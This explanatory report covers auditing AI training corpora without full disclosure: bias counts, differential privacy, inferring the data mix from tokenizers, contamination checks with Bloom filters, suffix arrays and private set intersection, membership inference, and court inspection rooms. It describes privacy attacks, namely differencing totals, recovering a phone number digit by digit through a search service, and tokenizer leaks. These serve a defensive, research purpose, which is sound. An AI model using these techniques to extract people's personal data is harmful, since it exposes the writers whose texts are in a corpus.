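| "he" | 100 million | 20,000 | 40,000 | +1 |
| "she" | 50 million | 10,000 | 5,000 | −1 |

"Engineer" appears with "he" eight times as often as with "she", partly because "he" is twice as common in the corpus overall. PMI corrects for this and leaves a difference of two points, which is a fourfold bias.

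The developer would have to publish only six numbers for this, none of which reveals a sentence. But "she became an engineer" and "she could never be an engineer" count the same toward those numbers. PMI is also unreliable for rare words. If two words each occur ten times in the billion sentences and appear together once by chance, their PMI is about 23.

### What counts have shown on open corpora

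Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, ran sixteen analyses on ten open corpora, including C4, the Pile and RedPajama. They processed more than 35 terabytes on one large server, so cost is a weak reason for developers not to run similar analyses.

Some of the tables exposed faults that the corpora's builders had not documented. About half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long, and these turned out to be mathematics exercises cut to that length. The scientific archive arxiv.org supplied more than 12% of RedPajama, while no website supplied as much as 0.05% of C4. Elazar and colleagues also estimated that mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual web corpus, contains four billion phone numbers, and they could report this without printing any of them.

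Later work has tested whether such counts predict how a model behaves. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used two tests that pair a stereotype with its opposite, such as a sentence about lazy Italians and one about diligent Italians. For each pair, they used PMI on a sample of the training corpus to determine which version the corpus favoured, then checked whether the model gave that version a higher probability. They studied open models from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families, whose training data and many intermediate copies are available. The models' preferences were unrelated to the corpus before training but correlated with it from about the 2,000th training step onwards. In OLMo 2, the correlation largely survived post-training.

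Changing the data had less predictable effects. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit, those trained without it were closer to neutral on gender in both tests. On race, the results of the two tests moved in opposite directions. An auditor can therefore use a PMI table to find associations that a model has probably learned, but the table does not identify which source the developer should remove.

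Word frequencies in a corpus can be a misleading guide to the associations of a specialised model. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares the two for ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, and finds that they pointed in opposite directions in seven of twelve comparisons. "Refused", for example, was more frequent for Black patients in the corpus, but the model associated it with them less. The sample is small, with only four words across the twelve comparisons, but the results are a good reason to test the model as well as the data.

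### How two totals can reveal one person

Totals that each cover many people can still reveal something about one person, because a reader can subtract one total from another. Suppose a corpus includes a health forum with 8,400 members, and the developer publishes a table of topics showing that 212 members have written about being treated for depression. A second table, broken down by age, gives the figure for members under 70 as 211. Anna, who often mentions her age, is the only member who is 70 or older. Anyone who knows this can tell that she has written about being treated for depression. If both figures had been 212, the reader would have learned that she had not.

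This is called differencing. A rule against publishing figures for small groups would not prevent it, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) points out, because both groups are large. Vaguer figures sometimes help. In an example from *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), a teacher announces that three pupils failed an exam, and a classmate can work out that Alice was one of them. If the teacher had said "two or three", the classmate could not have been sure.

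### How published averages revealed who was in a genetic study

In 2008, geneticists were surprised to learn that group averages can leak information about individuals. To find the causes of a disease, they compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each position a person has zero, one or two copies of a given variant, so their own frequency is 0, 50 or 100%. Researchers kept individual profiles confidential but often published each group's average frequencies, because they assumed that averaging over a thousand people would hide each person's data.

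Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it does not. They were mainly interested in crime scenes, where many people may have left DNA on the same surface, but their method works equally well on published averages. It requires the person's own genetic profile, the group's averages, and the averages of a reference population with similar ancestry. At each position, the method compares two distances:

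$$D=|Y-\mathrm{Pop}|-|Y-M|$$

Y is the person's frequency, Pop is the reference population's, and M is the group's. If she is in the group, her data pulls M slightly towards Y, so D is slightly above zero on average.

Her effect at any one position is tiny. If a variant has a frequency of 30% in the population and she has two copies, including her in a group of 1,000 raises the group's average by 0.07 percentage points. Chance differences between groups of that size are about fifteen times larger, but they largely cancel out over many positions, while she always shifts the average toward her own genotype. In simulations, Homer and colleagues found that 10,000 to 50,000 positions were enough to detect someone who made up between a tenth and a thousandth of a mixture. They then mixed real DNA from more than 40 people at a time and identified everyone in each mixture, with no false positives.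 In mixtures of two people, a parent's profile was enough to detect a son or daughter.

If someone's profile matches a study's patient group, she has the disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) therefore removed the averages from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared. The Wellcome Trust's consortium in Britain and the Broad Institute in Boston withdrew theirs too. Researchers could still apply to NIH for the figures under the rules for individual records. NIH (2008) noted that an attacker would need to already have the person's profile at 10,000 or more positions, and that few people outside research could obtain one. It knew of no case of anyone using the method against its data.

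On 1 November 2018, NIH (2018) reopened access to the summary results of most studies. In its statement on the change, *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, two officials explained that the results were very useful to research and clinical care, and that other public databases had been sharing similar ones in the meantime. They still knew of nobody who had been identified from such results, except in research designed to show that it was possible. NIH kept controls on studies with particular risks, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised traits. A draft policy from NIH (2025) moves further towards openness on summary results, which it mentions as a type of data that typically should not need control, though it would tighten control over individual genomic data.

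The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, since someone who secretly matched a neighbour would be unlikely to report it. Home DNA tests have also made profiles much easier to get than they were in 2008. Still, NIH was sensible to settle on weighing the harm a match could do, which is large for a stigmatised illness and small for most traits, rather than treating every possible leak as a reason for secrecy.

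For a training corpus, the risk grows with the number of figures published. A developer that published the frequency of every word and phrase would be in much the same position as the geneticists, because somebody with a writer's collected works could check those frequencies for thousands of tiny shifts towards her style.

### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed a general defence in 2006. Under differential privacy, a custodian adds random noise to each figure, and a formula limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

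$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with Anna's data as without it, so a reader learns very little about her from the result. If ε is 5, the limit is about 148 times, which protects her much less.

The usual method for a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise, its typical size, is the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε. If each person can change the count by at most one and ε is 0.1, the scale is 10 and the noise stays within 30 of zero 95% of the time.

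| True count | Published figure, 95% of the time | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 999,970 to 1,000,030 | 0.003% |
| 3 | −27 to 33 | 1,000% |

The noise barely changes the count of a million but hides the count of three. It also protects Anna. The developer might publish 219 and 203 instead of 212 and 211, and the difference between them would reveal nothing about her.

The protection weakens with each new figure because the values of ε add up. *Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis for the Federal Statistical Agencies* (2017) compares each statistic to a tiny cut, harmless alone but not in large numbers. Custodians therefore set a total, the privacy budget, and allocate more of it to the figures that matter most. If a total ε of 1 is divided evenly among 1,000 counts, the noise on each would stay within about 3,000, which is negligible for a count in the millions.

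Protecting writers is harder with web text, because one person may have written many pages and nobody knows which. To protect a writer with up to 1,000 pages, the developer must add 1,000 times as much noise as it would to protect a single page. In the running example, this would change the dialect's counts of two million documents before filtering and 500,000 after by up to about 30,000 each, if ε is 0.1 for each count. The researcher would then find that the filter removed between 73% and 77% of the dialect's documents. Even the lower figure is more than twice the rate for the whole corpus, so her conclusion would stand.

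### What noise does not protect

Developers worry more about revealing their data mix than about exposing individual writers, and differential privacy does not hide the mix. If 30% of a billion documents are code, the noise in the table above changes that share by a few millionths of a percentage point. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) notes that differential privacy measures the influence of single records and does not inherently protect properties of the whole dataset.

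*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen, 2022) adapts the idea to hide such properties, including trade secrets, and shows that the added noise weakens an attack that infers them. But noise large enough to hide whether code makes up 20% or 40% of a corpus will also hide most of what an auditor wants to know about the languages. A better compromise is to publish rates instead of shares. The filter's removal rates for the dialect and for the whole corpus show the bias without revealing how much of the corpus is in any language.

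### Reading the mix from a tokenizer

Many developers already disclose some information about their training data by releasing their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Customers who pay by the token use it to estimate costs. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, and merges it into a new token. The developer repeats this step, typically tens of thousands of times, and records the merges in order.

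Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realised that this order reveals the mix of the text. Suppose a tokenizer was trained only on English and code, and a semicolon followed by a new line occurs 12 times per thousand characters in code and never in English. The pair "t" and "h" occurs 20 times per thousand in English and twice in code. If the semicolon pair appears earlier in the list, it must have been at least as common in the mix. With c as the share of code, this means

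$$12c\ge 20(1-c)+2c$$

so c is at least two thirds. Each merge gives many such conditions, one for every pair that it beat. Hayase and colleagues collect them for up to 30,000 merges, using sample text for each category to get the counts, and have a computer find the shares that violate them least.

In tests on tokenizers trained on known mixes of data, the method's typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for languages. It was a little over one point for kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, because these share most of their vocabulary. The error for languages rose to nearly two points when the sample text came from Wikipedia and the tokenizer's training data came from the web.

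The method estimates that code made up 63% of the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. For the first Llama's tokenizer, the estimated shares of Chinese, Arabic and Hindi were all 0.0%, the kind of gap that a bias audit looks for. The method could not detect the dialect in the running example, though, because the dialect makes up about 0.0125% of the documents, which is less than the method's typical error.

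Estimates made from a tokenizer describe the data it was trained on, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of Llama's training mixture, but Hayase and colleagues estimate 23.1% for its tokenizer. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different selection of data. Llama 3 reuses the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so only the 27,744 merges that Meta added reveal anything about its own choices.

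Developers could hide more by not publishing the ordered merge list, since *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can run without it. But the list of tokens may reveal enough on its own, because token numbers usually follow the order of merging. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use these numbers to estimate how common each token was, then add up the estimates by category. On SmolLM, an open model whose data they could check, their estimates of the category shares had a relative error of about 6%. Outsiders cannot check such estimates for ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, though some of the researchers work on Qwen at Alibaba.

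This weakens the claim that publishing language shares would give away a trade secret, because rivals can already estimate those shares for any model whose public tokenizer reflects its training data. The claim is stronger for the choice of filters and the small, carefully chosen datasets used later in training, which the tokenizer does not reveal.

### Minimum cell sizes

The oldest safeguard for published tables is a minimum cell size, which means the custodian doesn't publish any figure about fewer than a set number of people, such as ten. This catches the single-person rows that ICPSR's reviewers look for, but a careless custodian can undo it by publishing the totals. If a table gives a total of 1,000 and rows of 600 and 397, the hidden third row must be 3. To prevent this, the custodian has to hide a second row or merge it with the third. Even without this mistake, the rule would not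 catch Anna's case, because 211 and 212 are both far above ten.

A string enters a tokenizer's vocabulary only if it is common enough, much as a table with a minimum cell size leaves out small counts, but the vocabulary still leaks information about the training text. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, test whether a particular dataset was part of a tokenizer's training text. They look for tokens that are rare in general but frequent in that dataset, since the dataset may have pushed them over the threshold. Raising the minimum count removes many of the rarest tokens and weakens the signal, but does not eliminate it. At the vocabulary sizes of commercial models, none of the defences that Jain and colleagues tried reduced the attack to random guessing. This leak could help a publisher find out whether a developer had used its archive.

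For a training corpus, the minimum should apply to the number of people or websites in a cell, not the number of documents, since one person may have written all 200 posts in it. Even a high minimum would have little effect on a bias audit, because the dialect's 500,000 documents are far above any plausible threshold.

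## Searching a training corpus without seeing it, and the test for contamination

The researcher in the running example cannot detect 500 leaked test questions from published totals, so they need membership queries, which check whether a given text is in the corpus. A developer can answer these queries without handing over the corpus, once both sides agree how much of a question must appear in a document to count as a copy.

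### Measuring overlap

Most developers look for contamination by comparing short sequences of text. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two such rules. For GPT-3, OpenAI treated a test question as contaminated if it shared any 13 consecutive words with a training document. For GPT-4, it used 50 consecutive characters.

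In one question from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest at $2 each. The model has to work out her daily income, which is $18. The question is 52 words long, so it contains 40 overlapping sequences of 13 words. The first is "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. She eats three for breakfast every", and the next starts one word later. A program looks up all 40 in the corpus. If a web page reproduces the whole question, all 40 match, but if it quotes only the first two sentences, which total 24 words, 12 match.

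Under the GPT-3 rule, a single match is enough, so the blog post would count as contamination. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, instead calculate the share of sequences that match:

$$\eta=\frac{\text{sequences of the question found in the corpus}}{\text{all sequences in the question}}$$

They call a question clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. They use 50-character sequences, but the arithmetic is the same. At 12 out of 40, or 30%, the blog post would make Janet's question suspicious.

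Xu and colleagues checked 24 tests against open corpora and recent web crawls. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, were dirty. An AI model classified 83% of the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline as appearing with their answers, in the test's own format. Because its text ends in 2022, DCLM-baseline contained none of the 30 questions from the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but three appeared in a crawl from January 2025. The highest figure, 40% for the reading test SQuAD, is less alarming than it looks because Xu and colleagues searched for the test's reading passages, which come from Wikipedia, and not its questions.

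A developer loses very little data by removing exact matches. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a check of 630 million documents against 303,139 items from 12 tests. Dropping every document that shared a 13-word sequence with any item removed 0.13% of the documents.

### Copies that share no long sequence

These rules miss reworded questions. Yang and colleagues had an AI model paraphrase the question about Janet's ducks, and the two versions share at most four words in a row. They then trained Llama 2 13B on paraphrased MMLU questions, and its score on the original test rose from 54.8 to 85.9. Training on a Chinese translation raised the score to 80.9. The models were trained on the questions 16 times, so these figures show how much contamination can distort a score, not how much it usually does. Overlap rules also produce false alarms, because unrelated multiple-choice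 questions often have the same list of options, such as "True, True" and "False, False".

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for reworded test questions in all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pre-training data for Ai2's Olmo 3. They computed an embedding for each text, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each test question, they took the nearest training items and asked an AI model whether learning to solve each one would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one such item for every question in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the questions from the programming contest site CodeForces.

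They then ran developers' published filters on the duplicates. The procedure Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.04% of the MBPP duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of either set, and all of them together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

It is debatable whether all of these duplicates are contamination. One MBPP question asks for a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and its match is a snippet with a Chinese comment that does so. This is a standard exercise for people learning Python, so a model that learned from it has arguably just learned the language. But Spiesberger and colleagues also showed that such material can inflate scores. They trained three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 rewritten versions of questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Each question in that half had four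 duplicates, which they estimated to be the natural rate. On the other half, which the models had not seen, scores were 10 to 11 points higher than those of models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during training.

### What a membership query must specify

Shen and colleagues note that membership queries work best for long and distinctive texts, because overlap is a fuzzy concept. A query service therefore needs rules for how long a match must be and how to treat differences in spacing, capital letters and punctuation. It also has to search post-training data. Ai2 filtered Olmo 3's training data for test questions, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of a logic test called ZebraLogic word for word in a post-training dataset. A service that searched only the pre-training text would have missed this overlap.

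The developer must also decide whether to return a yes or no, a count, or the matching passage. With a count, the researcher could tell whether her question appeared once or a thousand times. With the passage, she could see whether the answer appeared alongside the question. Each addition makes the service more useful to her but reveals more of the corpus.

### Fingerprints in a Bloom filter

A developer can answer yes-or-no queries without running a service. Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, propose that developers publish a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a text, a program applies several hash functions, each of which turns the text into a position in the row that looks random but is always the same for that text. The program then sets the bits at those positions to one. To test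 a text, it computes the positions again and reads the bits. If any bit is zero, the text is not in the set. If all of them are one, the text is probably in the set, although other texts may have set the same bits by chance.

Suppose the filter has m bits, n items and k hash functions. After a program has added all the items, any given bit is still zero with a probability of about e^(−kn/m). A false positive requires all k bits to be one, so its probability is

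$$p\approx\left(1-e^{-kn/m}\right)^{k}$$

Marone and Van Durme use about 14 bits per item in their Bloom filter. With ten hash functions, a fraction e^(−10/14), or 0.49, of the bits stay unset and 0.51 are set. A false positive occurs when all ten bits checked for an absent item are set, which has a probability of 0.51^10, about 0.0012, or one in 830 queries. They aimed for one in 1,000 and measured seven in 10,000 on newspaper articles written after the corpus was compiled.

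To save space, they divide the corpus into separate 50-character blocks and store each block once. Their filter for the Pile, an open corpus, is 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the text. A user cannot know where the blocks begin, so the program tests every 50-character sequence in her question. Any copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain at least one whole block.

The question about Janet is 280 characters long and has 231 such sequences. If a page in the corpus reproduces the question, four or five of them match, exactly 50 characters apart. If no page does, each sequence still has a one in 1,000 chance of matching, so about one clean question in five gives at least one false match. A test of 500 clean questions of that length would therefore give about 100 false alarms. Requiring two matches exactly 50 characters apart reduces the expected number to about 0.1. However,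 this rule would miss the blog post with the first two sentences about a third of the time, when the post contains only one whole block.

The filter hides the surrounding text, the web page, and the number of copies. Anyone can test a guess without being able to list the filter's contents. If it stored every overlapping sequence, an attacker with one match could find the next letter by trying each letter of the alphabet, and repeat this to recover the document. Because it stores separate blocks instead, the attacker has to guess the next 50 characters at once.

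Marone and Van Durme used the filter to find test material in the Pile, including a complete document from a 2020 English–Inuktitut translation test. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a 26-gigabyte filter for the training data of a code-writing model. An extension for a popular code editor uses it to warn programmers when the model's output overlaps with that data. Short items are harder to check. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), which applies the same tool to small bug fixes, warns that padding a snippet with the code before it can produce a match on the padding alone.

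### Search indexes that return the text

A full search index also shows the text around a match. The fastest indexes for exact phrases use a suffix array, a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates it with the word "banana". Sorted alphabetically, its endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", which start at positions 5, 3, 1, 0, 4 and 2, counting from zero. To find "ana", a program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. It finds the neighbouring entries 3 and 1, the two positions where "ana" occurs. Searching a corpus of a trillion tokens this way takes only about 40 checks.

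*Infini-gram* (2024) applies this to training corpora and needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the list. For the roughly six trillion tokens behind Olmo 3, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports an index of 52 terabytes that took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to build. At a typical cloud price of about five cents an hour, that is around $3,000, so storage is the larger burden. Xu and colleagues compress the index to 44% of the size of the text, but with their version, counting a very long string can take 25 seconds, and users cannot efficiently search for two phrases in the same document.

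Ai2 uses infini-gram to trace a model's answers back to its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the model OLMo 2 32B. The tool finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the corpus and keeps those with the least common combinations of words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

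Liu and colleagues traced a model's claim about Seattle's Space Needle to web pages where a reader could check it, and a line in a Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about hobbits. They also traced a step in the model's solution to an AIME problem to the model's post-training data. That step was a standard combinatorics formula, so the match is not evidence that the problem leaked. They warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer.

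The researcher would search such an index for her questions. The search would find partial copies and show her where they came from but, like the filter, would miss paraphrases. *BenchMarker* (2026) finds infini-gram significantly less accurate than web searches judged by AI models at spotting leaked multiple-choice questions.

Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, try to extend the index beyond exact wording. An AI model suggests synonyms and related terms for a query, and their system searches for combinations of them. On a collection of web pages with known relevant documents, the original keywords could reach 70% of those documents and the expanded ones 85%. After ranking, only 39% were among the first 1,000 results. The method is useful for exploring a corpus but too unreliable to show that a question is absent.

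These methods handle the question about Janet's ducks as follows. "Search by meaning" refers to the combination of embeddings and an AI judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used.

| Copy in the corpus | Bloom filter | Exact search index | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question, word for word | Four or five matching blocks | Found, with its source | Found |
| First two sentences only | One or two matching blocks | Found, with its source | Usually found |
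| Paraphrase | Missed | Missed | Usually found |
| Chinese translation | Missed | Missed | Found if the embeddings cover both languages |

### When the questions are secret too

A search service requires the researcher to submit her test questions, and if the developer keeps them, they can end up in the next model's training data. This already happens by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of published evaluations which found that 42% may have leaked test data to OpenAI, because the researchers had used services whose terms allowed training on users' input. The survey counted 4.7 million leaked items from 263 tests.

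Private set intersection lets two parties find out which items their lists share without showing each other the rest. If the researcher sent ordinary hashes of the questions, the developer could keep them and recognise the questions when somebody later put them to the model. A standard method instead uses secret numbers, a for the researcher and b for the developer.

The developer turns every block of the corpus into a number H(y) with a hash function, raises it to the power b, and gives the researcher the results. She turns a block of her question into H(x), raises it to the power a, and sends it over. The developer cannot recognise it without knowing a. The developer raises it to the power b and returns it, and she then cancels her own power:

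$$\left(\left(H(x)^{a}\right)^{b}\right)^{1/a}=H(x)^{b}$$

She looks for this value in the developer's list. If it is there, her block is in the corpus. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, which makes it impractical to work out a or b from the results.

In a toy example, the prime is 23, H(x) = 3, a = 4 and b = 7. She sends the remainder when 3⁴ is divided by 23, which is 12. The developer raises 12 to the 7th power and returns the remainder, 16. She then raises 16 to the 3rd power, which cancels her power of 4 because raising to the 4th and then the 3rd power changes nothing with these numbers, and gets a remainder of 2. The developer's own entry for the block, 3⁷, also leaves 2, so the block matches.

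The developer learns only how many blocks the searcher asked about, and the searcher learns nothing about blocks she did not ask about. She cannot test a block without the developer's help, so the developer can limit the number of queries, which it could not do with a published Bloom filter. The developer could still put its list into a Bloom filter to save space. Like the other disclosures, this method relies on the developer using the real corpus.

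Private set intersection recognises only identical blocks, since changing one letter produces a completely different number. Matching by meaning is at an early stage. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a test in which each party holds a private set of short encyclopedia abstracts and the system must identify which of 14 topics appear in every set. Recognising a paraphrased exam question is much harder than recognising a topic.

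A test owner can also avoid the problem by never releasing the questions. Rajore and colleagues built a system that scores a model on a test without revealing the test to the model's owner or the model to the test's owner. Running Llama 2 7B in a protected area of a processor, which hides its contents even from whoever operates the machine, added about 1% to the time per question. A purely cryptographic version took about 230 times as long and exchanged 199 terabytes of data for some 5,000 questions. This approach protects future tests, but it cannot show whether the test the researcher has already used leaked.

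### Limits on use

A search service can reveal more than its designers intend. Suppose it returns exact counts for any phrase, and somebody searches for "Anna's phone number is" followed by each digit from 0 to 9. The search that finds a match gives the first digit. Repeating this for each remaining digit gives a ten-digit number in at most 100 searches. Marone and Van Durme warn that users could extract whole documents from a suffix array in the same way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes personal, copyrighted and toxic material easier to find. Ai2 publishes the data anyway, so OLMoTrace adds little risk, but for a secret corpus the search service might be the only way to get at such material.

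A Bloom filter protects such details better, partly because it produces false positives. An attacker who knew the other 40 characters of the block containing Anna's number could try all ten billion possible numbers. But with one false positive per 1,000 queries, about ten million wrong numbers would match along with the right one. A longer detail that fills several blocks would not have this protection.

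A developer could require queries of at least 50 characters, but an attacker who knows the 50 characters before a phone number could still extend them. A safer design would return one grade per question, such as clean, suspicious or dirty, and limit how many nearly identical questions one person can submit. The limit should count questions, not sequences, since checking 500 questions as long as Janet's against a Bloom filter takes about 115,000 lookups. These controls conflict with private set intersection, because a developer that cannot see the questions cannot tell that one of them is about a neighbour's illness.

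### Tests that need no disclosure

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour alone whether an item was in its training corpus. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O’Reilly and Strauss (2025) used it to investigate whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books from the publisher O'Reilly Media, which one of them founded. They divided 34 books into 13,962 paragraphs and had another company's model write three paraphrases of each. They then asked OpenAI's models to pick the original from the four versions, presented in each of the 24 possible orders.

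A model might recognise human writing without having seen the book it came from. The test therefore compares books published before the end of the model's training data with books published after it, which the model could not have seen. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen older book gets a higher recognition score than a randomly chosen newer one, so 50% means no difference. GPT-4o scored 82% on paywalled text and 64% on the free previews. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54% on paywalled text and 64% on the previews.

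Rosenblat and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4o on the paywalled books, but they called the finding preliminary and listed several limits. They tested few books, so the uncertainty is large. Users could also have pasted the passages into ChatGPT. GPT-4o picked the right version 78% of the time even for books it could not have seen, and the researchers expect the method to fail for single paragraphs once that rate passes about 96%. Newer models are much more capable, so they are probably closer to that threshold.

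Language also changes over time, so a model might recognize older books more easily even if it wasn't trained on them. As a control, they tested GPT-4o Mini, which has the same training cutoff, and it scored only 55 to 56%. But a smaller model may be worse at detecting changes in language, so this control is weaker than they suggest.

Rosenblat and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Michael Duan and others, which found that most membership inference methods barely beat guessing on large language models. The same year, Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed that simple classifiers that don't use the model at all can outperform published methods, because the texts labeled as seen and unseen differ in date or style. Zhang, Das, Tramèr and Gautam Kamath argue that these methods cannot prove that a model trained on particular data, because proof requires a known rate of false alarms, which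 nobody can measure without a copy of the model trained without the data. The tests work better on whole books than on single paragraphs, so the researcher might learn that a model had trained on much of her test, but not on which questions.

She could instead write a new test of the same kind and difficulty and compare a model's scores on the two. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that some models' scores dropped sharply when researchers did this for GSM8K. The difference in scores measures how far her test overstates a model's ability, which is what she ultimately cares about. But good questions take a lot of work to write, and the comparison fails if the new ones are slightly harder. Searching the web for her old questions takes much less work, although it would miss copies in licensed archives and users' conversations.

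Developers' own contamination reports take no work from an outside researcher, but none of the releases that Islam and Zaman audited came with a complete one. Even a careful report can be wrong. Ai2 filtered Olmo 3's training data, but copies of the ZebraLogic benchmark remained. Outsiders found them only because the data was public, and Ai2 then fixed the error. A developer with a secret corpus could make the same mistake in good faith and never discover it.

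### What would settle the 500 questions

A Bloom filter would be the cheapest way to check for word-for-word copies. If the four billion documents average 6,000 characters, they contain 480 billion blocks, and the filter would take up about 840 gigabytes, small enough for one hard disk. At the speed Marone and Van Durme reported for the Pile, building it would take about 8,500 processor hours and cost a few hundred dollars. The researcher could download it and check her test questions on her own computer without showing them to anyone. A developer that wanted to limit queries could use private set intersection, which would roughly double the computing cost if a processor core can handle 20,000 blocks a second. The filter would also have to cover the post-training data.

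Finding paraphrases and translations requires searching the text itself by meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight high-end GPUs to compute embeddings for 260 gigabytes. At that speed the example corpus would take about 1,500 GPU-days, or roughly $90,000 if a GPU rents for $2.50 an hour. An AI model would then compare each of the 500 questions with its 100 nearest documents, which costs little. The total is a small expense for the developer of a leading model, which could reuse the embeddings for every later test. But the search needs both the questions and the corpus in readable form, so either the researcher has to trust the developer with her questions or the developer has to let her run the search on its machines.

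## Supervised access to training data, from court inspection rooms to hardware enclaves

A developer can also let a researcher search the corpus on its own machines while monitoring what she does and checking what she takes away. The outsiders who have had such access to a leading lab's data got it by suing for copyright infringement. American lawsuits have a stage before trial, called discovery, in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. In these cases the main evidence is the training corpus.

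### A locked room in San Francisco

Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates were among the authors who sued OpenAI for training its models on their books. In September 2024 a magistrate judge adopted an inspection protocol that their lawyers and the company had agreed on, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism reported that OpenAI had never before let an outside party view its training data. The authors' representatives had to view the data in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no connection to the internet or any shared network. They had to show identification and sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement, and they could not bring in electronic devices. They could take notes but not copy any of the data.

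The New York Times and the Daily News, which were suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, signed a similar agreement in October, the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). The publishers must name each expert five business days before her first visit. She works on a laptop that connects only to the machine holding the data, and she has a file that lists the datasets and explains how to search them. OpenAI's staff may watch from outside the room, but only to make sure that she copies none of the data. She types her notes on a second computer. The notes may include statistics, such as the number of matches, but no text from the corpus, and she may not encrypt them. At the end of the day she copies them to a drive under supervision.

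A reviewer who needs a passage for a court filing saves it in a folder called "Print Request" with its file name and line numbers. OpenAI then has seven business days to object or hand over an electronic copy, and a judge settles any dispute the two sides cannot resolve. The notes and copies are for "attorneys' eyes only", so the lawyers may show them only to the few people the court's protective order allows.

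The arrangement resembles ICPSR's physical enclave, except that the custodian is also the defendant. A bias auditor could do a lot under these rules, since the notes may include statistics such as the number of dialect documents before and after filtering. But she would have to be a party to the lawsuit, and the count would have to be relevant to it.

### Six hours for one book

Searching the data was harder than getting access to it. The law firm Sterne Kessler explains that lawyers modelled these protocols on the rules for inspecting source code, although a training corpus is far larger than a program's source code. The authors' team had to cancel a search for a single book in one of OpenAI's datasets because it would have taken more than six hours.

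The authors then asked for a copy of an entire dataset, "English Colang", which OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, arguing that handing over the rest would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system. The authors replied that the long documents would not reveal every infringement. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that on 27 January 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers the complete dataset. The court also let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications under seal. A few lawyers therefore received the highest level of access on Shen and colleagues' scale, while the public could not learn the dataset's size, which the scale places at the lowest level.

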